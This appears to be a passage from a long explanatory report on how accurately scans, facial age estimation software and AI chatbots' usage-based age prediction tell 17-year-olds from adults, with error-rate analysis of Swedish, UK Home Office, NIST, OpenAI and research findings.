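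In June 2020 the government appointed a judge, Maria Eka, to lead an independent inquiry. She published her interim findings in *Granskning av Rättsmedicinalverkets metod för medicinsk åldersbedömning i asylprocessen* (Utredningen om medicinsk åldersbedömning, 2021). At her request SBU, the state agency that evaluates health technology, reviewed the science and judged the evidence insufficient for both knees and teeth. It found 20 tooth studies with a low risk of bias, but considered their populations too different to pool. It also said that nobody could calculate the probability that a person was under 18 without knowing the ages of those tested.

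Eka did not call for an end to the tests. She thought a probability of being over 18 was more useful to the migration authorities than a most likely age, but said the agency should have published a full account of its evidence, assumptions and errors before it started. The agency had revised its model, so identical scan results led to differently worded statements in different years. She declined to say how much error was acceptable, though she thought an age test should misjudge fewer children than adults. The Swedish method does so on the agency's figures, with error rates of 10% for children and 22% for adults, but not on Mostad and Tamsen's, which are 33% for children and 7% for adults.

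The government gave the inquiry until May 2024 to commission the missing research on knees and teeth in combination. The agency has since widened its model, which estimates whether someone is over 15, 18 or 21, in criminal as well as asylum cases (Rättsmedicinalverket, 2024). *A probability model for estimating age in young individuals* (2024) set out to develop a validated model for the same three age limits.

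### Comparing two ages

The British committee proposed using scans to test whether the claimed age was possible and to compare it with the age that social workers had assigned, rather than to estimate age directly. The comparison uses a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the scan result at the assigned age divided by its probability at the claimed age. A ratio above 1 favours the assigned age, and a ratio below 1 favours the claimed age. The committee treated ratios above 100 or below 1/100 as strong evidence, and those between 1/10 and 10 as weak.

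Suppose a young man says he is 17 and social workers conclude that he is 21. The percentages below are invented, and the calculation assumes that knees and teeth develop independently.

| Scan result | Probability at 17 | Probability at 18 | Probability at 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee finished | 10% | 25% | 90% |
| Tooth finished | 5% | 10% | 60% |
| Both finished | 0.5% | 2.5% | 54% |
| Only knee finished | 9.5% | 22.5% | 36% |

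If both are finished, the ratio is 54 ÷ 0.5 = 108, which is strong evidence that he is 21 rather than 17. If only the knee is finished, the ratio is 36 ÷ 9.5, or about 4, which is weak evidence. Under the Swedish rule of 2017, he would have counted as an adult in both cases.

The ratio compares only the two ages that go into it. If the young man is really 18, the fair comparison is 2.5 ÷ 0.5 = 5, so the scan that seemed to rule out 17 is only weak evidence against it. Both 18 and 21 are adult ages, and age disputes at the border are often about people close to 18.

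To turn a ratio into a probability, a decision-maker also needs to know how likely each age was before the scan. If the two ages were equally likely beforehand, a ratio of 5 makes 18 about 83% likely. If reliable school records had already made 17 five times as likely as 18, the same scan would make the two ages equally likely. The committee said that the ratio expresses the "balance of probabilities", the usual standard of proof in civil courts, as a single number, but that is true only if both ages were equally likely before the scan.

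The approach still has two advantages over a verdict. Social workers must finish their own assessment before they see the scan, so it can't influence them, and the result shows how strong the evidence is. In one of the committee's illustrations, a claimant says he is 17 years and 7 months old, but social workers put him four years older. If his hand, tooth and collarbone are all still developing, the ratio is 1/375, which strongly supports his account. The committee admitted that its curves rest on few studies, with little data on asylum seekers, and that allowing for this would move every ratio closer to 1.

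### Why Britain gave up on scans

British ministers did not put the committee's proposal into practice. In July 2025 the border security minister, Angela Eagle, told MPs that the Home Office would pursue facial age estimation instead. She said in UK Parliament's *Age assessment checks* (2025) that this method could produce workable results much faster than X-rays or MRI, at a fraction of the cost, and without a physical procedure or medical supervision. The Home Office confirmed in May 2026 that it was no longer pursuing scans.

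These are good practical reasons, especially for quick decisions at the border. But Eagle did not claim that the software is more accurate around age 18. The committee had considered it in 2022 and found that it needed more independent research, and tools suited to young asylum seekers, before anyone used it on them. The choice also replaced a method whose biology is well studied with one whose accuracy on this group had not yet been tested.

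### Lessons for automated checks

Developers of automated age checks can run the trial that Sweden skipped by testing the complete procedure on people of known age who resemble its future users. The trial needs many people close to the age limit. A knee study by the Swedish health board covered 119 males in eight age bands, or about 15 per band. If none of 15 boys aged 17 had shown a fully mature knee, the true share of 17-year-old boys with one could still have been as high as 18%. Ruling out an error rate above 1% would require testing about 300 people aged 17 without a mistake.

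Developers should publish the errors separately for each age. *Rättsmedicinskt utlåtande om ålder*, Rättsmedicinalverket's sample report to the migration authorities, warns that about 10% of children "near 18" may be misjudged. Elsewhere the agency defines that group as everyone from 15 to 17, and its estimate for 17-year-olds is twice as high. A single error rate for all of an AI service's users aged 13 to 17 would mislead in the same way, because 13-year-olds are much easier to tell from adults than 17-year-olds are.

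The wording of a result matters less than how it is used. The Swedish agency never declared that a scan showed someone to be an adult. It used phrases such as "indicates" and "possibly indicates". Mostad and Tamsen ignored these gradations in their analysis because the migration authorities turned the statements into decisions about age anyway. A border officer who receives an estimate from a face scan can at least weigh it against other evidence, provided the estimate comes with its margin of error. ChatGPT's age prediction switches an account to teen mode without a person weighing the evidence, so a doubtful prediction has the same effect as a confident one.

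## How accurate is facial age estimation near 18?

The best facial age estimation systems are off by about 2.5 years on average for people aged 16 to 18, and they tend to overestimate teenagers' ages. The number of children they classify as adults depends on the quality of the photograph and how far above 18 the operator sets the cut-off. With a poor photograph and a cut-off of 18, the system the Home Office has chosen classifies more than two thirds of 16-year-olds as 18 or over.

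### From photograph to estimate

Facial age estimation software converts a camera image of a face into numbers, then uses those numbers to estimate an age. Athar, Koner and colleagues (2026) built one such system, SwinAge, for Aadhaar, India's national identity register, to flag people who misstate their age when they enrol. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* describes it in unusual detail.

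SwinAge first finds the face and five points on it: the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. It then rotates, shifts and scales the picture until those points sit in standard positions in a 112-by-112-pixel square. Skipping this alignment raised the mean absolute error from 2.94 to 3.77 years.

A neural network, a program with millions of adjustable values, then converts the aligned picture into figures that describe the face. The developers took about four fifths of SwinAge's 36 million values from a network that other researchers had trained to recognise faces. They adjusted only the remaining fifth, using 1.45 million enrolment photographs. SwinAge doesn't identify anyone, but its training contradicts the Home Office's public assurance that age estimation and facial recognition systems learn in completely different ways from different data.

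The last step produces a single number, and training pushes that number towards middle age. Training penalises large errors, so for an ambiguous face the program learns to give roughly the average age of similar-looking people. Suppose the training photographs include four similar faces, three of 16-year-olds and one of a 24-year-old. Their average age is 18, which is two years too old for most of them.

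Athar and colleagues found that SwinAge overestimated the ages of young people and underestimated those of old people in every set of photographs they tried. Overestimates gave way to underestimates at about age 30 to 40. For people under 20, the average overestimate was 0.3 years in the Aadhaar photographs, 0.8 years in a set of police mugshots and almost six years in a set of celebrity pictures.

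### NIST's four sets of photographs

NIST tests developers' age estimation software on photographs of people whose ages are on file. The evaluation is ongoing, and a developer can submit a new version every four months. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes tests on about 11 million photographs from four US government sources. The table shows mean absolute errors, in years, for people aged 18 to 24, from the August 2025 edition. "Best" is the lowest error any system achieved on that set of photographs.

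| Photo set | How officials took the photographs | Best | Cognitec | Yoti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots | By US police after an arrest | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Application | At interviews in US immigration offices, with proper lighting and a plain background | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Visa | At US consulates in Mexico | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Border | By webcam at US border crossings | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.3 |

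Age is hard to estimate from border photographs because the officer has little time to take them. According to NIST (2026), the eyes are on average 38 pixels apart in these photographs, against 69 in visa photographs, and many travellers are badly lit or facing away from the camera. Hanaoka and colleagues compared border and application photographs of the same population, so the difference in error comes mostly from the camera and the conditions. The loss of accuracy varies widely between programs. Yoti's error was a full year higher on the border photographs than on the application photographs, while the lowest error rose by only 0.2 years.

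The technology has improved. On the visa photographs from NIST's 2014 tests, the best mean absolute error fell from 4.3 years to 3.1 in the first edition of its new evaluation, in May 2024. (The 2.6 in the table covers only people aged 18 to 24, so it is not directly comparable.) But Hanaoka and colleagues themselves warn against judging an age check by its mean absolute error.

Results have kept changing since. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* covers an edition of 15 May 2026, in which a new version from the German company Dermalog passed 1.7% of under-age people at a challenge age of 25, give or take one percentage point. This was the lowest rate of any system. Dermalog's previous version had passed about 15% of 17-year-olds at that setting in August 2025. The two figures may cover different groups, but the improvement looks large.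 Singal (2026) reported in September, in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, that the ranking of systems changes with the ages, populations, image resolution and cut-off that a buyer cares about.

That makes it easy for suppliers to choose a flattering figure. Cognitec (2025) announced that it had the best average ranking in NIST's test, based on its ranks across both sexes and six regions of birth. This is a legitimate measure, but in the table above Cognitec is level with the best system on visa photographs and behind it on the other three sets.

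Yoti, a British supplier of age checks, shows the same problem. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reports that NIST measured an error of 1.71 years for Yoti's newer version on higher-resolution pictures of white men aged 18 to 30. Yoti says this matches its own tests. The figure describes adults in good photographs, and an older Yoti version had an error of 4.3 years on border photographs. For ages just below 18, the more useful independent figure is the 2.06 years that NIST found for people aged 13 to 16, which Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti* reports as the lowest error of any system for that group.

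### The system Britain chose

The Home Office signed a contract in May 2026 with Cognitec, a facial recognition company, to supply the software for the border. Lighthouse Reports then analysed NIST's results for the version Cognitec had submitted at the end of April. The software estimated that more than two thirds of the 16-year-olds in the border photographs, and more than a third of those in the better-quality application photographs, were 18 or over.

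NIST's web page plots the share of 16-year-olds whom the software puts at or above each possible cut-off age, but does not list the estimates themselves. Lighthouse Reports extracted the chart's numbers from the page's code and calculated the distribution of estimates by subtracting each share from the one for the previous cut-off. For example, if the software puts 80% of 16-year-olds at 17 or over, 68% at 18 or over and 55% at 19 or over, it must have estimated 12% of them as 17 and 13% as 18.

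The two-thirds figure is the height of the curve at 18, so it does not depend on this reconstruction. It also means that the software overestimated the age of most 16-year-olds in the border photographs by two years or more.

NIST's page gives curves only for people aged 16 and 25, so the analysis has no figure for 17-year-olds, who would presumably fare worse than 16-year-olds, or for 18- and 19-year-olds whom the software takes for children. The headline shares measure the raw estimates, with no margin above 18. The Home Office suggests that it may use a margin, which would lower the error rate of a border procedure. The shares also average over large differences by sex and region of birth.

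The Home Office had already tested seven systems on 2.5 million images, most of them from visas and residence permits, according to a leaked internal report from April 2025 obtained by Lighthouse Reports. The best supplier's software gave 17-year-olds an average estimated age of over 18. If its errors were spread evenly around that average, a cut-off of 18 would have classed more than half of the 17-year-olds as adults. It is unclear whether that supplier was Cognitec.

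The test included pictures of only about 500 people taken at their first encounter with officials, which is when officers normally dispute someone's age. These pictures were "routinely worse" than later photographs of the same people, so much so that officials couldn't tell whether the camera or the person's health had caused the poor estimates. They suspected that trauma and hard journeys make people look older, which would make children more likely to be treated as adults, but they could not test this systematically.

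The department refused a freedom of information request for the report, saying that officials needed a "safe space" to debate the issue, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm*. Days before announcing the plan, it also disbanded its scientific advisory committee on age. Two former members told Lighthouse Reports that the department had not consulted them. One of them, the medical statistician Tim Cole, suspects that ministers wanted to avoid a damning verdict, but he offers no direct evidence of that motive.

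In reply to the investigation, the Home Office said that the software does not overrule human judgement and that officers will still treat people as children when in doubt. It also said that the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, will independently review the testing and trial reports. The Home Office did not dispute the error rates, and its defence depends on officers not deferring to wrong estimates.

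Cognitec said it was not allowed to comment on the Home Office project. It said differences between groups affect every program in NIST's test and are often related to image quality, and that its own differences are low for software of similar accuracy. It also said it did not understand where the figures came from. Lighthouse Reports pointed the company to the NIST page and heard nothing more.

In June 2026 more than 60 organisations, including the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote to the border security minister, Alex Norris, to object to the plan (Collings, 2026, *EFF Joins 60+ Groups Urging the UK to Halt Face Estimation*). The timetable had not changed by November, according to Jha. The Home Office's May guide names no cut-off for border use. In October the campaign group Foxglove, in *Email Shabana Mahmood*, accused the Home Secretary of refusing to publish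 the plan's impact assessments. Without the cut-off and the results from photographs taken at the border, outsiders can't work out how many children the finished system would misclassify as adults.

### What a higher cut-off changes

NIST's figures do show what a margin can achieve with good photographs. For each age from 14 to 20, Hanaoka and colleagues give the share of people whom each program estimates to be at least 25, and the share it estimates to be at least 28. A service using either cut-off would treat children estimated at or above it as adults, and would ask adults estimated below it for more proof. The table gives both errors for four of the 33 programs, using the application photographs.

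| Program (August 2025) | 17-year-olds treated as adults, cut-off 25 | Same, cut-off 28 | 18-year-olds asked for proof, cut-off 25 | Same, cut-off 28 | 20-year-olds asked for proof, cut-off 25 | Same, cut-off 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96% | 99% | 88% | 97% |
| Idemia | 1.9% | 0.7% | 97% | 99% | 90% | 97% |
| Yoti | 6.7% | 1.9% | 91% | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Viante | 37.3% | 9.5% | 55% | 87% | 31% | 72% |

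With Cognitec's program, raising the cut-off from 25 to 28 reduces the number of 17-year-olds treated as adults from 27 to 6 per 1,000. It also raises the number of 20-year-olds who must show proof of age from 875 to 968 per 1,000. With Viante's program, far fewer young adults must show proof, but more than a third of 17-year-olds pass at a cut-off of 25. This is because the program gives high estimates to everyone near 18, so the low number of adults who need proof is little evidence that it can tell the two groups apart.

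The effect of a margin is even clearer in comparison with the Lighthouse Reports analysis. With a cut-off of 18, Cognitec's software classified more than a third of 16-year-olds in application photographs as adults. With a cut-off of 25 the figure was 1.6%, and with 28 it was 0.4%. The first result comes from the 2026 version and the other two from its predecessor, but the difference is far too big for the change of version to explain.

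A margin doesn't make the software any better at separating 17 from 18, however. British scientists proposed a likelihood ratio for judging bone and tooth scans, and counted anything below 10 as weak evidence. At a cut-off of 25, Cognitec's program passes 4.4% of 18-year-olds and 2.7% of 17-year-olds, a ratio of only about 1.6. The ratio for 20-year-olds compared with 17-year-olds is 4.6.

An estimate below 25 is even less informative. The program returns one for 97% of 17-year-olds and 96% of 18-year-olds, so it tells an officer at Dover almost nothing about whether a teenager is 17 or 18. The software should be more useful for identifying a 35-year-old who claims to be 17, but border officers can probably recognise most of those people without it.

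The rates in the table are also the favourable ones. NIST averaged them over both sexes and six regions of birth, weighting each group equally, and found that programs passed children more often in its poorer photographs. Programs designed only to judge whether someone is over 18 did no better than programs that estimate an age and compare it with the cut-off.

### A small average error and many wrong decisions

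SwinAge, the Indian system, had a respectable average error of 2.94 years in a test on 283,515 photographs, but its estimate was more than five years from the recorded age for 19.5% of the photographs. It also placed 21.4% of people aged 60 or over below 60, the age at which some pensions start in India. Its estimates skew towards middle age, so it underestimates older faces and tends to place people just past 60 under 60.

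SwinAge's result at 18 looks much better. It placed 5.67% of under-18s at 18 or over and 2.35% of adults below 18, but the under-18s include babies and primary school children, whom nobody mistakes for adults. If the test had equal numbers of children at every age from 0 to 17, and only 15- to 17-year-olds were mistaken for adults, SwinAge would have classed about 34% of those teenagers as adults. The real share depends on the mix of ages in the test, which Athar and colleagues balanced by age group. They say their error rates would be higher if they had counted only people near the limit.

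As with the Swedish scans, a combined figure for even a narrow range of ages hides large differences between those ages. Hanaoka and colleagues found that, at a cut-off of 25, Cognitec's program passed 0.3% of 14-year-olds and nine times that share of 17-year-olds.

SwinAge also shows that a margin can reduce both errors at once if people whose estimates fall within it get a different check. Athar and colleagues let the program decide only when its estimate was at least 1.8 years away from 18, and sent everyone else to a document check. Children wrongly placed among adults fell from 5.67% to 2.15%, and adults wrongly placed among children from 2.35% to 0.78%. With a margin of 2.9 years, the shares fell to 1% and 0.38%. The program still settled more than nine cases in ten, but most of those people were nowhere near 18. The document check probably settles most cases involving 17- and 18-year-olds.

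Athar and colleagues compared the software's estimates with the ages that people had declared to Aadhaar, the same records the software is meant to check. Their error rates therefore show how well the software agrees with the register. The problem is worse in asylum cases, because the Home Office can only measure errors on people whose ages it knows, while officers would use the software on people whose ages it doesn't know.

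### A selfie taken for an AI service

A user who takes a selfie to prove that they are an adult usually has a better camera, better light and more time than someone who has just landed at Dover. NIST's results on border photos are therefore probably too pessimistic for AI services, and its results on application photos and mugshots may be a closer guide. NIST has few images that resemble selfies. It bought some of the self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina has taken almost daily since 2000, but these show how much the estimates vary for one man's face and provide no evidence about teenagers.

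The software should also overestimate young faces in selfies, because that error comes from its training and not from the camera. Its estimates for 17- and 18-year-olds should still overlap too. A service that accepts anyone the software estimates to be 18 or over will let in many 17-year-olds, however good their phone cameras are.

The NIST test by Hanaoka and colleagues also left out disguises, cosmetics and repeated attempts, all of which are possible when people check their age on a phone. A 16-year-old who wants the adult version of a chatbot may try to look older, and may try as many times as the service allows. If a program passes 2.7% of 17-year-olds on one photograph, and each new selfie were an independent chance, five attempts would let through about 13%. Estimates for the same face will be similar, so the true figure should be lower, but repeated attempts still raise a teenager's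 chance of passing above the single-photograph rate.

An AI company could have its own chatbot estimate age from the selfie. Athar and colleagues tested this approach with three general-purpose models that accept images, from NVIDIA, Google and the Chinese Qwen team, using a simple prompt and no extra training. On the Aadhaar photographs, the models' average errors ranged from 4.2 to 5.1 years, compared with 2.9 for SwinAge. Stronger models may have narrowed the gap, but a company would need to measure its model's errors at ages 17 and 18 before relying on it.

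## How well can an AI service infer age from how someone uses it?

There is little public evidence of how well AI services infer age from use. The best-known figure, from a newspaper report in March 2026, is that OpenAI's system at times mistook about 12% of under-18s for adults. Researchers have matched that rate on invented conversations, but several leading chatbots failed a small test on real writing by a 17-year-old. The method suits companies because users don't have to do anything and the service already holds the data. But Lueks and colleagues found no clear data on its effectiveness and rated the assurance it gives as low. They note that some experts think it works better as a signal that someone needs a more precise check.

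### How ChatGPT reaches a prediction

Anyone who gives ChatGPT an age from 13 to 17 goes straight into teen mode, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), so age prediction matters most for people who gave an adult age. The prediction combines the stated age with the account's history, hours of use and topics of conversation, but OpenAI does not disclose how much weight each signal gets or how much use the model needs before its first prediction.

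None of these signals proves much alone. *Amid legal battles, social media companies are trying harder* (Ortutay, 2026) gives an example from Instagram, where someone offline during school hours is probably of school age. But teachers are offline then too, and a question about quadratic equations could come from a pupil, a parent or a maths tutor. TechRadar expected new accounts, late-night users and people asking about teenage subjects to be put in teen mode by mistake, though it had no data to support this.

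OpenAI was still developing the system when it released it, and said in January that using it on real accounts would help the company learn which signals improve accuracy. An error rate measured one month may therefore be out of date the next.

When a new prediction overrides the date of birth a user gave, OpenAI shows the new age category in the settings, but the user cannot edit the date of birth there. An account leaves teen mode when a verified date of birth shows that the user has turned 18, or when ChatGPT "determines" that the user is an adult. OpenAI does not say whether a prediction alone is enough to end teen mode. It stops predicting the age of anyone who has verified it.

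As with repeated selfies, each new prediction is another chance to make a mistake. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested one of Google's models on short recordings of 28 children aged 5 to 10. The model was asked 27 times whether each child was over 13, with different background noise. It got 6% of the answers wrong, but it misjudged 68% of the children at least once. It did not misjudge any child most of the time. A service that acts on every new prediction will therefore make more mistakes than one that waits for several to agree, and OpenAI does not disclose which it does.

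### What teen mode restricts

Teen mode reduces exposure to graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. It also restricts sexual, romantic and violent role play. OpenAI shows no advertisements in teen mode.

OpenAI added more protections in August 2026, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens. The chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence, and it reminds users to take breaks. If a teenager seems to want a finished homework answer, it can steer them towards Study Mode, which uses guiding questions to work through the problem. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts about signs of self-harm or eating disorders, but they cannot read the conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found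 in October that some of these protections failed in testing.

### The 12% figure

The Wall Street Journal reported an error rate for OpenAI's age-check system in a story about the company's plan for an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the system "at times" misidentified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases, and about 100 million under-18s used ChatGPT each week. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* omits "at times", which makes the rate sound more settled than it may be. OpenAI postponed adult mode indefinitely in early March, partly because of internal concerns and technical problems.

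Taken at face value, the figures imply 12 million children a week (12% of 100 million). But neither account states the ages of the people tested, how OpenAI knew them, the cut-off it used or how many adults the system wrongly flagged.

Without a breakdown by age, nobody can tell how often the system misses users just below the limit. In an invented example, a system that missed 2% of users aged 13, 4% at 14, 8% at 15, 16% at 16 and 30% at 17 would miss 12% overall if the age groups were equal in size.

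The cut-off matters because OpenAI could have reached 12% by flagging many adults. If 100 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were children, every 1% of adults misclassified would put 7 million people in teen mode. Nobody has published the actual share of adults misclassified.

An error rate can also change a lot depending on how doubtful cases are counted. Stewart and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged children aged about 8 to 11 to be over 13 in 42.5% of its answers about six-second recordings. It often declined to answer. Counting those refusals as "child" lowered the error rate to 15%, while counting them as "adult" raised it to 80%. OpenAI defaults to teen mode when it is unsure, but it is unclear from the press reports whether the 12% allows for that.

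Even if the 12% figure is correct, it does not determine how many children use the adult version, because those who state their real age go into teen mode anyway. Suppose 60 million of the 100 million give their real age and 40 million claim to be adults. If the system misses 12% of both groups, 4.8 million children end up in the adult version. The system may do worse on children who lie, however, because a false date of birth is itself misleading evidence. If it misses 4% of those who give their real age and 24% of those who lie, the overall rate is still 12%, but 9.6 million children get the adult version.

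Laws on age checks don't set an acceptable error rate, so Stewart and colleagues had to choose their own. They judged that an age check isn't effective if it treats more than 5% of children as over 13. Their standard was for children well below the limit, so it would be hard to meet for 17-year-olds.

OpenAI has not replaced the 12% with a figure of its own, and its August announcement gave no error rate for age prediction. It promised to publish what it learns and pointed to new tests for under-18s, but those measure how its models respond to sensitive requests, not whether the system recognises a teenager. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, by Torney and Radesky, published on the day of the launch, listed the detection of teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age among the unknowns. When someone is logged out, the system has no account history to analyse.

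### What other services do

Other companies use similar clues but treat the accounts they flag differently. Meta requires users of Instagram and Facebook to be at least 13. According to Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026), its software searches posts, comments and profiles for clues such as birthday celebrations and mentions of school grades. In some countries it also scans photos and videos for signs that someone is under age. Ortutay reports that Meta also uses people's likes, friends and login times. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta's AI assistant would stay open to teenagers with default protections, while parents would be able to block Meta's AI characters.

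Anthropic sets a minimum age of 18 for its chatbot, Claude. In certain US states, app stores must share users' ages with app developers, and Anthropic uses this information to block people under 18. It also flags users who say in a chat that they are minors. In December 2025 it was developing a system to detect "subtle conversational signs" that a user is under age, according to The Verge Today. Gizmodo reported that it would automatically deactivate the accounts of suspected minors.

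| Service | Minimum age | Evidence used | What happens to a suspected child's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13 | Stated age, topics, hours of use, account history | Moves into teen mode |
| Instagram and Facebook | 13 | Posts, photos, likes, friends, login times | Suspected under-13s: deactivated, then deleted without proof of age. Suspected 13- to 17-year-olds: moves to a restricted Teen Account |
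| Claude | 18 | Statements and signs in chats, app-store age in some US states | Deactivated, or blocked on the mobile app |

Google began using watch histories in 2025 to tell adults from minors on YouTube, according to Ortutay. That history would be hard to interpret if a family shared one account.

An adult wrongly judged to be under 18 is worse off on Claude than on ChatGPT, because Claude has no version for teenagers that they could use instead. Anthropic's task is simpler than Meta's in one respect, because it only has to find people under 18, while Meta has to find both under-13s and teenagers who claim to be adults.

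None of these companies gives an error rate in the documents above. Meta expects its new methods to increase the number of under-age accounts it finds and removes, but a higher count could include more mistakes. Its $18 billion settlement with US states in August 2026 may produce better evidence. Ortutay reports that Meta agreed to regular outside audits and to specific goals for the share of minors it identifies as over 18.

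### Guessing age from conversation

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, tested whether software could tell from a conversation alone if the speaker was under 18. They generated 8,328 conversations in Chinese, some based on requests for emotional support and others on school and adult study topics. The final test used 1,665 of these, split almost evenly between minors and adults, and none directly stated the speaker's age or stage of life.

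The researchers compared a Google model given a plain prompt with the same model given extra rules. The rules require the model to quote evidence from the conversation and establish whom each clue is about, because a user worried about a school exam may be a pupil's mother. The error rates below follow from their published results.

| System | Children treated as adults | Adults treated as children |
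|---|---|---|
| Google model, plain prompt | 12% | 18% |
| Google model with extra rules | 10% | 6% |
| Chinese language model trained on the examples | 36% | 31% |
| Safety classifier trained on the examples | 47% | 6% |

The extra rules cut the share of adults wrongly flagged by two thirds, but the system still missed almost as many children as it did with the plain prompt. The best system also treats a speaker as an adult when there is too little evidence, whereas OpenAI's default is to treat them as a minor.

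Zhang and colleagues' 10% miss rate is close to ChatGPT's reported 12%, but they knew each speaker's stage of life because they assigned it when they created the conversation. Their test therefore measures whether software can recognise their idea of how a minor talks, and real teenagers may be less typical. The results also give no error rate for each age, so they don't show how well the system does at 17. Zhang and colleagues say that the output alone should not trigger high-stakes automated actions.

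Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, used handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness from three community-college students whose recorded ages were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old wrote a formal, cautious paragraph and the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. Lee asked six models to match the answers to the students and, separately, to estimate each writer's age without a list of options.

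| Model, July 2026 | 17-year-old's answer matched to an adult | Average stated confidence | Age estimate about right without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 8% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 81% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 90% | 88% | 0% |

Random guessing would attribute the teenager's answer to an adult 67% of the time, so three models did worse than chance on that answer. Even the best two placed the 17-year-old's age within three years, or within the range they gave, in only a quarter to a third of open estimates. Lee used only three texts, chosen because they defy stereotypes, so these percentages aren't error rates for teenagers in general. They show how a model can mistake a teenager who writes formally for an adult.

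Lee also found that for five of the six models, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. OpenAI's rule of defaulting to teen mode when the system is not confident protects a child only if confidence is low when the system is likely to be wrong, and a 17-year-old who writes formally could produce a confident wrong answer. ChatGPT's age prediction uses more than one paragraph of text, so its confidence may be more reliable than that of these models.

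Age estimates also depend on how much text a system has. Stewart and colleagues gave models transcripts of 250 children aged roughly 8 to 11 speaking in class. From the words alone, a Google model and GPT-4o each judged more than half of the children to be over 13. From recordings of the same speech, they did so in 12% and 2.5% of their answers, respectively. When the researchers cut the transcripts from 30 seconds of speech to six, the Google model's average estimate rose from 11 to 16 years. Both are older models, but short samples are a problem for any service with new users. Lueks and colleagues warn that age inference does not work until an account has enough history, which could encourage people to create accounts and abandon them quickly.

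Age inference has an advantage over a selfie check when the user has an established account. Lueks and colleagues point out that an older friend can help a teenager past a single check but cannot easily change months of account history. Continuous checks could also reveal that a child is using an adult's account. But the service has to keep monitoring its users. In a 2024 Australian survey that Lueks and colleagues cite, about two thirds of adults were comfortable showing an official identity card, but only about 16% were comfortable with technology that tracks their online activity to guess their age.

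### Why a stated age is a poor test of a prediction

Online services and researchers often have only the ages people declare, as was the case with SwinAge, the Indian age estimator. Children who want adult access have a reason to lie about their age.

Suppose a service has 100 child users, of whom 60 give their real age and 40 claim to be adults. Its system recognises 48 of the honest children and 10 of those who lied. A test against stated ages would show that it missed 12 of 60 children, an error rate of 20%, when it actually missed 42 of 100. The test would also record 10 false positives, because the children who lied are listed as adults. If the developer made the system better at recognising such children, its score would get worse.

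The problem is worse if the stated age is also one of the signals, as it is in ChatGPT, because a model could then score well by repeating what users typed. The public does not know which ages OpenAI used to test its model.

Researchers who study teenagers on the discussion site Reddit face the same difficulty. *Adolescence to Adulthood Online* (2026) took ages from users' own posts and used them to calculate the users' ages when they wrote other posts. The researchers removed 145 accounts that gave contradictory ages. This catches people who lie inconsistently, but a younger user who consistently claims to be 19 stays in the data as a 19-year-old.

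*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) used a language model to find posts by 13- to 17-year-olds. A post qualified if it stated the writer's age directly or combined clues such as homework, prom and parental control, but slang was not enough. The researchers treated the result as a screening label, not as verified information about the writers. This is a sensible way to find relevant posts, but using the labels to test age inference would be circular. Lee's 17-year-old mentions neither school nor parents, so the rules would probably leave him out, and the test would not show when a system misjudges people like him.

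A better test would recruit teenagers whose parents confirm their dates of birth, include some who gave a false age, and report the errors separately for 16- and 17-year-olds. OpenAI could start with accounts that parents have linked to their own, although supervised teenagers may use ChatGPT differently from those who hide their age.

### Officers and software reading behaviour

Border officers and ChatGPT both use behaviour to estimate age. Officers have only a short interview, while ChatGPT's prediction can draw on months of use but not on the person's face.

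In Zhang and colleagues' study, fifty adults in their twenties read 40 of the test conversations, weighted towards difficult ones, and judged age correctly 73% of the time. They were right on 83% of the easy ones, but on the five that the researchers had classed as borderline they were right only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The readers were not trained officers and never met the speakers, so the result is only a rough guide to how well officers judge age at Dover.

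Lee's study suggests that officers and software could make the same mistake. The 17-year-old may have sounded older because he was writing for a teacher. A teenager answering an immigration officer's questions is also addressing someone in authority, and may seem composed for the same reason. The Home Office's two-officer rule helps less when both officers make the same assumption. Lee's three weakest models also shared an error, as each most often attributed the teenager's answer to the same wrong person, the 28-year-old woman.

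Nobody routinely checks an officer's judgement of a migrant's age against a known date of birth, and OpenAI has published no such check on its predictions. OpenAI does learn some users' real ages, because adults who appeal can show an identity document. TechRadar reported that OpenAI would refine its model using feedback from users. If most corrections come from adults wrongly flagged as children, training on them could make the model flag fewer people and so miss more children.

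## Which people do the errors fall on?

In tests, facial age estimation software mistakes African teenagers for adults more often than it does other teenagers, and most programs make this mistake more often with girls than with boys. Border officers and social workers probably also misjudge some groups more than others, but there is less evidence about them. Age inference is the hardest method to assess because OpenAI has not published its error rates for any group.

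### Region of birth and sex

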